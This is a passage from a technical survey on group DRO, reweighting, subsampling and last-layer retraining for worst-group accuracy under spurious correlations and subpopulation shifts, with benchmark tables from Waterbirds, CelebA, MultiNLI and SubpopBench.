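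| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | enough features to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a trainer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

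The proposed explanation is that training favors the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. In one synthetic dataset, 2,700 of 3,000 training examples follow a spurious correlation and 300 don't. The spurious feature has little noise, so a model that relies on it has to memorize only about 300 exceptions. The feature that determines the label is noisier and gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorize about 480. The first solution requires less memorization, but it fails on new examples from the minority. If only half the examples followed the correlation, the spurious feature would have 1,500 exceptions, and the second solution would require less memorization. In that balanced case, larger models did have lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

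Memorizing costs something because the max-margin classifier is also the one that separates the data with the smallest parameters, up to scaling, and each memorized example requires larger parameters. The paper proves that this can push worst-group error above two thirds in a sufficiently large linear model, while a small reweighted model stays below one quarter. The theorem requires the majority to make up at least 99.95% of the data, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in real datasets. (Removing majority examples, unlike down-weighting them, does change the solution, because the max-margin classifier depends on which examples are present.)

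In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of image and language networks under ordinary training (ERM) and found that larger size did not hurt worst-group accuracy. Among pretrained models, larger size consistently improved it on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The harm from larger size in the other study came from losing the benefit of reweighting, so shrinking the network makes sense mainly for someone who has group labels and won't regularize.

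### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the exponential tail of the usual losses is to blame, not interpolation itself. They replace the tail with a polynomial one, for instance a loss of $1/m$ for margins above 1. Multiplying all the parameters by ten then divides every example's loss by ten, so the examples keep their relative importance however large the parameters become. For linear models, training converges to the direction that minimizes

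$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

over parameter vectors of length one that classify every example correctly. Here $m_i$ is the margin on example $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss decays.

On the two points used earlier, training with the logistic loss leads to the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) for any positive example weights. With the loss $1/m$ and 90% of the weight on the first example, the direction is (0.79, −0.58, 0.20), and the first example's margin is about 2.6 times the second's. The two models classify both training points correctly but have different boundaries.

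The best weights can be much larger than the usual ones. In a two-class model where one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, Wang and colleagues prove a good error bound for the loss $1/m$ when the weight on the rare class is about $\tau^3$. With an imbalance of 10 to 1, this weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one eighth when the imbalance is severe, however much data there is.

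They then trained neural networks on imbalanced cat and dog photographs and on 2% of CelebA, continuing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. With importance weights, the polynomial loss beat cross-entropy on both datasets, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Combined with group DRO on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 8% better than that of another loss that also adjusts margins.

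These figures overstate the practical advantage. Early stopping improved both losses, and on CelebA it left no statistically significant difference between them. On the cat and dog photographs, the rival loss was 2% ahead after more thorough tuning. A trainer who wants to interpolate can therefore change the loss instead of regularizing, but this isn't clearly a better way to handle a shift. It also doesn't help with regression under the squared loss, where the earlier uniqueness proof applies.

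### How far this applies to fine-tuned models

The wide-network theorem assumes that the network starts from random weights, while most of the experiments on group DRO fine-tune a pretrained network. The theorem's conclusion could still hold if fine-tuning barely changes the gradients that act as the network's features.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the linear description on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. It often worked when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles pretraining, but it did not work well for the standard method of adding a new output layer.

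More recent evidence is also mixed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters keeps fine-tuning close to the linear model, and notes that fine-tuning doesn't always stay close without it. But the same kind of penalty made the weights matter in the two-point example. A penalty strong enough to justify the linear theory may also stop the network from interpolating, in which case the theory no longer predicts that DRO and ERM will agree.

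Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that fine-tuning can either reuse fixed features or learn new ones, depending on the scale of the initial parameters in different layers. They prove this for a simplified network and observe similar effects in image networks and transformers. But learning new features isn't enough by itself to preserve the gain from reweighting. In their simplified network, a version of the argument about training inputs still holds after a change of variables, so the example weights should again have no effect on the solution if training reaches zero loss.

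The length of training probably matters more than whether the network is close to linear. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a model that learns its features freely. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, ERM takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Suitable weights make the model learn both at about the same speed but don't change the final solution. In a small test on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10, ERM separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183, while the reweighted network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The theory covers rare classes rather than rare groups within a class, and it describes the fit to the training data rather than accuracy on new data. Still, it could explain why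 group DRO did well after one epoch on CelebA but no better than ERM after 50.

Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but point out that on large benchmarks of real shifts, DRO rarely beats ERM even with early stopping. Their theorems assume training without early stopping, so they can't explain those failures. The theorems also don't rule out gains in ordinary use. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, group DRO noticeably raised average group accuracy on most datasets. On one synthetic dataset, nearly all minority examples had been misclassified, and group DRO got about half of them right, though accuracy on the majority groups fell somewhat.

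The linear theory fits best when a trainer freezes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer, because that layer really is linear. But there the training data often outnumber the parameters, so the model can't fit every example and the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that equalizes the error rates of two classes in this situation, assuming the squared loss and normally distributed features. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data and there are $\delta$ parameters per example, the weight is

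$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The usual weight for a 20% minority is 4. The formula gives a weight of 7 when there is one parameter for every five examples. With two parameters for every five examples, no finite weight can equalize the error rates.

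## Do data balancing and last-layer retraining do as well?

Group DRO gives small groups more weight and adapts that weight as the losses change. If most of the improvement comes from the extra weight, a trainer could skip the worst-case objective and balance the data instead. Idrissi and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that balancing the groups did as well as group DRO on three of the four standard datasets.

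### Seven methods with similar tuning

They compared ERM and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data and with a seventh method, Just Train Twice. Reweighting draws examples from small classes or groups more often, so that each appears equally often in training. Subsampling discards examples before training until every class or group is as small as the smallest. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly with ERM, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first one got wrong are repeated many times.

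For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and batch size, and trained five models with each. They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
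|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting classes | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling classes | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting groups | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
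| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead in the last column comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly less than group subsampling (82.2%). A significance test comparing the three methods that use group labels in training found a difference only on MultiNLI.

Reweighting classes needs no group labels in training, but it beat ERM by 2.7 points on average. On CelebA it more than triples the weight of blond men because only 14.9% of the people in the training set are blond.

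Subsampling groups was also much cheaper. An epoch took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO.

### Why ERM did so much better than before

ERM scores 85.5% on Waterbirds, 22 points above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, and 79.7% on CelebA, 32 points above their 47.8%. Group DRO's advantage over ERM therefore shrinks from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA, but it hardly changes on MultiNLI.

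Both studies used the same pretrained network on the image datasets and chose the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. Their protocols differed mainly in how widely they searched for settings. Sagawa and colleagues tried only three settings for ERM on each image dataset, while Idrissi and colleagues varied the learning rate, penalty and batch size independently. Their best ERM setting on Waterbirds used a low learning rate (0.0001), a mild penalty (0.001) and batches of only four photographs, and training stopped after about 257 epochs on average. Small batches make the updates noisier, which may have had a regularizing effect, but no experiment isolates the cause.

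ERM also depended more on finding a good setting. On Waterbirds, the five best settings gave 79.4% to 85.6% for ERM and 86.4% to 88.2% for group DRO. Someone who can do only a few training runs may therefore see a larger advantage for group DRO than the main table shows.

The comparison also puts group DRO at some disadvantage. It scored 87.1% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 91.4% in the original study. Idrissi and colleagues' listed hyperparameters don't include the adjustment for group size, which raised Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds result by about 6 points.

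### The exception

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO did best on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is mild. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so even an ERM model has to learn other features to do well. Balancing removes the correlation completely but has a major drawback, and group DRO can correct for the correlation more gently.

For subsampling, the price is easy to see. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, so balancing all six groups leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Idrissi and colleagues argue that reweighting has a similar effect if training stops early, because it then never reaches many of the common examples. If a group has $N$ examples and training makes $k$ random draws from it, the expected number of different examples seen is

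$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right).$$

The best reweighting run on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs. By the formula, it had by then sampled about 64% of the largest group, which is 28 times as many different pairs as subsampling keeps from that group. Yet the two methods' worst-group accuracies differ by less than a point, so lost data can't be the whole explanation. Equal weights may be too strong a correction for this dataset, as Sagawa and colleagues suspected, but neither study tried milder ones.

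### Removing examples and reweighting them

Idrissi and colleagues also repeated the selection using only weakly regularized models, meaning those trained with the mildest penalty and no early stopping. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, full tuning | Weak regularization only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | 9.4 points |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 points |
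| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 10.3 points |

With weak regularization, subsampling the groups beat group DRO by 7 points. This is consistent with the interpolation theory described earlier. Under that theory, rescaling the examples' losses stops mattering once the network fits every example, but subsampling changes which examples it has to fit.

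In the Waterbirds dataset, a rule that uses only the background is wrong on 240 of the 4,795 training photographs, so a large network can rely on the background and memorize the 240 exceptions. Subsampling leaves 56 photographs in each group, or 224 in all. The background rule is wrong on half of these, so relying on it no longer reduces how much the network has to memorize.

Subsampling classes lacks this advantage because it leaves the correlation between bird type and background in place. About 95% of the remaining landbirds are on land, and the method lost 8.5 points.

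Subsampling groups works even though it discards 95% of Waterbirds and 97% of CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data. They recommend trying subsampling first.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise explanation for linear max-margin classifiers. With one feature and two classes, such a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest points of the two classes. These are extreme points of their classes, and they are usually more extreme in a larger sample.

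Suppose both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The common class has 10,000 examples centered at −4, and the rare class has 100 examples centered at 4. The largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.85 above the center, and the smallest of 100 draws is about 2.51 below it. The closest points are at −0.15 and 1.49, so the boundary midway between them is at 0.67 instead of 0. This raises the rare class's error rate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 10,000. Cutting the common class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to around 0.

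When each class has a large group and a small one, and a spurious feature shifts their centers apart, the imbalance changes the boundary's direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the large group's points spread out far enough, the classifier converges to the one it would have learned without the small groups. Roughly, this means that the small group's points lie within the region covered by the large group's points. None of the small group's points can then be closest to the boundary, so they don't influence it.

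The result depends on how the features are distributed. If they follow a uniform distribution, the most extreme values in large and small samples are almost the same, so subsampling brings no benefit. The theorem also works best for a weak spurious feature, since a strong one would separate the two groups of points.

To see whether this matters in practice, Chaudhuri and colleagues refitted the last layer of fine-tuned ResNet50 networks on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four, a setting closer to their theory. The groups' features also had visible tails, unlike a uniform distribution. But other explanations of why subsampling helps would predict the same gains, and Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the tails might contribute.

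### Group DRO as a search for the right mixture

Group DRO and fixed weights are also closely related in theory. As described earlier, a local minimum of the DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* proves a converse for a version of DRO that subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \,\bigl(L_g(\theta)-r_g\bigr).$$

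If each $r_g$ is set to group $g$'s loss at a local minimum of the average loss on a fixed mixture, every difference in the formula is zero at that point. A nearby model with a lower maximum difference would have a lower loss for every group, and so a lower average loss on the mixture, which contradicts the point being a local minimum. A model trained on balanced data therefore also solves a DRO problem, but one that accepts a different level of loss for each group.

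The paper concludes that for practical purposes, an efficient DRO algorithm does not differ substantially from ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture. With non-convex losses, a DRO solution can in principle be a local maximum of the mixture's loss, which ordinary training would avoid. But the usual DRO algorithms, which adjust the group weights step by step, also fail to find such solutions.

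On this view, group DRO helps mainly by finding the mixture of groups automatically. Giving each group an equal share is a good guess on Waterbirds and CelebA but apparently a poor one on MultiNLI.

The automatic search can also go wrong when one group's loss stays high whatever the model does, for example because its photographs come from a bad camera. Group DRO will then concentrate on this group, even if tiny improvements there cause large losses elsewhere. The paper recommends first training a separate model for each group and using that model's loss as $r_g$, so that DRO targets the groups that fall furthest short of what is achievable. If a group's own model isn't good enough, DRO can't help, and the trainer needs better data or a different kind of model.

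### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing all the training data requires a group label for every example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reduce this requirement to a small held-out set. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
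2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it. The frozen part turns each input into a list of features.
3. Take held-out data with group labels, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

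The retraining has only one hyperparameter to tune, the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it using half of the validation data, then refit on all of the validation data. Once the features have been computed, the retraining takes minutes even on a dataset of 1.2 million images.

The table compares the results Kirichenko and colleagues report for the three methods. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets match Sagawa and colleagues' results.

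| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Average: ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 87.2% |

DFR's worst-group accuracy is within 1.5 points of group DRO's on three datasets and 3 points lower on MultiNLI. Averaged over all four datasets, the difference is half a point.

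DFR and group DRO use different information, though. DFR needs no group labels in the training set, but it trains its last layer on the validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, those data are as balanced as the test set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should use them to improve the model as well as to tune it. They also found that retraining on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training data.

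### Better features or a better last layer?

DFR can only work if ERM has already learned the features that matter. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds models on birds against a plain gray background. An ERM model with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the original photographs reached 93.7% on the gray ones. A model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94% on the gray photographs, compared with 38.4% on the originals. These models could recognize the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

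Pretraining on a large collection of photographs probably helps here, but Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in small networks without pretraining. They joined an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one that determined the label. When the easy image predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a refitted last layer could recover the harder feature with high accuracy. When it predicted the label every time, the networks' predictions did not depend on the harder image, and accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Even then, refitting the last layer gave good results when the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

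*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to test whether group DRO improves the features or only the last layer. If group DRO learned much better features, it should stay well ahead of ERM after both networks get a new last layer in the same way. Across several problems, ERM's features were highly competitive with group DRO's, so most of group DRO's advantage on these problems seems to come from how the network combines its features. The paper also found that a pretrained network can reach about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new last layer alone, which makes Waterbirds a weak test of how well either method learns new features.

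Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) doubt that retraining the last layer is always enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in the training data showed a colored patch on the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

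| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for the group where ERM did worst. But a different group did worst after retraining, so worst-group accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy of any group, rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

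DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, and some of the features this discarded responded mainly to patches. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and reweighting can't separate two signals that share a feature.

ERM did about equally well on malignant lesions with and without patches, so patches don't seem to have been its main problem there. It probably missed many of these lesions because they make up only 12% of the training data. After retraining, accuracy on both classes was higher with a patch than without one. The pasted patches may have looked different from the real ones, which would have given the new last layer another shortcut.

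Useful information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the new classifier choose features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, a medical image dataset, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the last layer seems to retain most of the useful information on these datasets.

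### A test with eight minority examples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared DFR and group DRO under much harder conditions. They trained small networks from scratch on five image datasets, four of which they used in two versions with different group sizes. Each of those eight versions had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had about 1,200 training images, with at least 93 in each group.

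| Average over the nine versions | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the group accuracies | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% |

Group DRO had higher mean group accuracy than DFR on five of the nine versions and higher worst-group accuracy on seven. The results varied widely. On one version of a smile-detection task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% and DFR's was 34.1%. On the other version, group DRO's was 42.7% and DFR's was 1.5%.

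The design put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training images rather than held-out ones. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images in this subset correctly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining could change little. On the follicle images, where the network still misclassified 18% of the balanced subset, DFR beat group DRO by 3.5 points in mean group accuracy.

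Delzer and Bender didn't run group DRO in its usual form either. They applied it to networks that had already finished training with ERM, so it too had little training loss to work with. But it could change every layer, which matters when a network trained from scratch on 800 images hasn't learned good features. In one version of a synthetic task with colored squares, group DRO reached 61.3% mean group accuracy, compared with 52.1% for DFR and 51.1% for ERM.

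This flexibility made training take much longer. DFR typically finished within a few epochs, while group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. On datasets this small, even the longest runs took less than two hours, but the difference would matter more for a large model.

Both methods scored far below one that generates new training images, which had a mean group accuracy of 84.1%. However, that method had the advantage of a teacher model, trained on balanced data, that labelled the generated images.

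## Which kinds of shift can robust training protect against?

Most of the comparisons so far tested one kind of shift, a change in the proportions of known groups. DRO's guarantee covers only the distributions in its ambiguity set, so that set is a good first guide to which other shifts the method might help with.

### What the ambiguity sets leave out

Group DRO can only reweight whole groups, and DRO with an f-divergence ball can only reweight training examples, so neither uncertainty set includes distributions with new kinds of examples.

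A change in the labels can fall outside both sets even if the inputs look the same. Suppose a model has to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones from cap color alone. In the two forests used for training, every red mushroom was poisonous and every brown one was edible. In a third forest, every red mushroom is edible and every brown one is poisonous. Edible red mushrooms and poisonous brown ones keep a probability of zero whether the trainer uses the two forests as groups or reweights single mushrooms. The rule "red means poisonous, brown means edible" therefore makes no errors on any distribution in either set, but it misclassifies every mushroom in the third forest.

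Now suppose that 10% of the mushrooms of each color broke the color rule in both training forests. Every mixture of the two forests has 10% exceptions, so the third forest is still outside group DRO's set. A chi-square ball can include it by giving the exceptions a weight of 9 and all other mushrooms a weight of 1/9, which requires a radius of about 3.6. But the guarantee is nearly useless, because the color rule's worst-case error over that ball is 90%.

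The guarantee becomes useful when the input has another feature that predicts the label everywhere. If the input also shows the gills, and the gills identify poisonous mushrooms in every forest, the link between color and poison is a spurious correlation. A trainer can define four groups by color and label, so that any model relying on color has a high loss on some group. Training can then lower the worst-group loss by making the model rely on the gills instead. This requires some mushrooms in the training data that break the link between color and poison.

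### Four shifts in one benchmark

SubpopBench, the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, tests several kinds of shift with the same algorithms. They describe each input $x$ by core features, which determine the label, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

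The first factor is assumed to stay fixed. The second measures how strongly an attribute indicates a label, and the third is the label's frequency. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 26% of all birds. Leaving the core features aside, a water background therefore multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7, from 23% to 85%. In the test set, the background doesn't predict the label, so a model that learned the second factor is overconfident.

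Four basic shifts follow from this:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a particular label in training but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others in training but not in the test data.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training but not in the test data.
- Unseen attributes: attributes that never occur in training appear in the test data. (Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalization.)

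The mushrooms described only by cap color don't fit this scheme, because the label changes while the model's input stays the same.

For each of the 20 algorithms on each of the 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best one with three random seeds. In total they trained over 10,000 models.

Most of the datasets combine several shifts. Waterbirds, for example, has the first three. Its spurious correlation is also unusually strong. On a scale from 0 (the attribute gives no information about the label) to 1 (the attribute determines the label), Waterbirds scores 0.67, and no other dataset with attribute labels scores above 0.13. A method that does very well on Waterbirds may therefore gain much less on other datasets.

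### Results without attribute labels

In the main experiments, the algorithms had no attribute labels in either the training or the validation data. Without them, Group DRO has to treat each class as a group, so it minimizes the loss on the worst class and can't distinguish waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water.

Average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 57.8% for CVaR-DRO, 64.5% for group DRO, 64.3% for resampling the classes and 66.2% for DFR, the last-layer retraining method described earlier. Algorithms consistently beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They gained little under attribute imbalance, and nothing when the test data had attributes absent from the training data.

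These results are stronger evidence that group DRO helps with class imbalance than that it helps with differences between groups. Its largest gain was on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which one label is much rarer than the other. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, but resampling the classes raised it to 74.3%.

### Results with attribute labels

The appendix reports a second set of results in which the algorithms had attribute labels, so group DRO could work as designed. Yang and colleagues picked these models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which shows the best each method can do but makes every figure somewhat optimistic.

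The appendix's overall averages are doubtful because the figures for three datasets don't match those datasets' own tables. For Living17, a set of animal photographs, the overall table gives ERM's average accuracy, 28.2%, instead of its worst-group accuracy, 8.7%. The figures also differ for CXRMultisite, another set of chest X-rays (50.1% in the overall table and 0.0% in its own), and MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes (83.1% and 18.7%). The averages without attribute labels probably have the same problem, since they include similar values for these three datasets. The table below gives worst-group accuracy on the other nine.

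| Dataset | Shifts | No attribute labels: ERM | Group DRO | With attribute labels: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 73.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 68.3% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| CheXpert | both imbalances | 41.7% | 74.7% | 50.2% | 74.5% |
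| CivilComments | both imbalances | 63.2% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| NICO++ | both imbalances, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 31.1% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| ImageNetBG | unseen attributes | 76.8% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 78.2% |

(ERM's figures differ between the two settings because attribute labels change which of its models gets picked.)

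Attribute labels make a large difference under attribute imbalance. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, group DRO did slightly worse than ERM without attribute labels but beat it by 9.2 and 5.5 points with them. A method that uses only class labels can't detect the imbalance. The finding that algorithms can do little about attribute imbalance therefore doesn't hold for group DRO when it has the right groups.

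Here are the averages over the same nine datasets:

| Method | No attribute labels | With attribute labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| CVaR-DRO | 61.2% | 66.6% |
| Group DRO | 66.6% | 73.9% |
| Resampling | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| Reweighting | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| DFR | 69.7% | 72.0% |

With attribute labels, group DRO beat ERM by about 9 points, but fixed weights did just as well, which agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' results on data balancing. The 9-point figure may understate the gain over ERM because it leaves out three datasets. On one of them, MIMICNotes, worst-group accuracy was 18.7% for ERM and 72.6% for group DRO, according to the paper's table.

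### Why unseen attributes are different

A group with no training examples has no training loss, so group DRO can't give it more weight. The results fit this, but two of the three datasets with unseen attributes are poor tests of group DRO. In ImageNetBG, the training images are ordinary photographs and the test images show objects in front of random backgrounds. In Living17, the training and test images show different subclasses of each kind of animal. Neither dataset has attribute labels, so group DRO uses the classes as its groups in both settings. The classes are already the same size, so reweighting them changes nothing, and group DRO's scores are identical to ERM's.

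NICO++ is a better test. It has 60 classes of objects in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light, and Yang and colleagues removed from the training set every combination with fewer than 75 photographs. A test photograph may therefore show an object in a context that the training set never pairs it with, even though both appear there separately. Group DRO's lowest accuracy on any combination was 37.8%, no better than ERM's 37.6%. ERM's average accuracy on the same test set was 84.5%. The lowest accuracy is a noisy measure, because it is taken from about 350 combinations with 50 test photographs each.

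Better pretraining helped where the algorithms didn't. With ERM, a vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 20% on NICO++. Pretraining on 14 million photographs raised this to 48%, and pretraining on 3.6 billion from Instagram raised it to 50%. On Waterbirds, the same three models reached 51.2%, 69.9% and 82.7%. A larger pretraining set probably contains many of the combinations that the training set lacks. On CheXpert the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 48.7%, while DFR reached 69% to 73% with the same pretrained models.

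### Rebalancing the features or the classifier

Yang and colleagues also split each network into a part that computes features and a classifier on top. They trained each part either normally or with balanced data, and compared worst-group accuracy with ordinary ERM:

| Shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
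| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, nearly all the benefit comes from the classifier, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA. Under attribute imbalance, only the features matter, which suggests that ERM learns too little about rare attributes for a new classifier to compensate. But a gain of 1.1 points is small, and these results are averages over a few datasets, most of which have more than one kind of shift.

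SubpopBench tests only one attribute at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that when a dataset has several spurious attributes, making a model rely less on one can make it rely more on another.

### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO's assumption that each group stays the same is a strong one for a group with a few dozen examples, which may all come from one corner of a much more varied population. Jo and colleagues tested it by changing only the minority group in three datasets:

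- In a colored version of the MNIST digits, the minority group is red digits from 5 to 9. These are upright in training but rotated by 90 degrees in the test set.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training, such as mallards and grebes, and all seabirds in the test set, such as gulls and pelicans.
- In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training, and all of them wear glasses in the test set.

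The table compares the worst-group accuracy of group DRO and three other methods that use group labels, first on the original datasets and then on the shifted ones. LISA trains on blended pairs of images. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds more data. The version of DFR used here retrains the last layer on training data rather than held-out data.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
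|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 90.6% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% |
| DFR | 59.8% → 28.0% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% → 65.3% | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6% → 71.8% | 90.8% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

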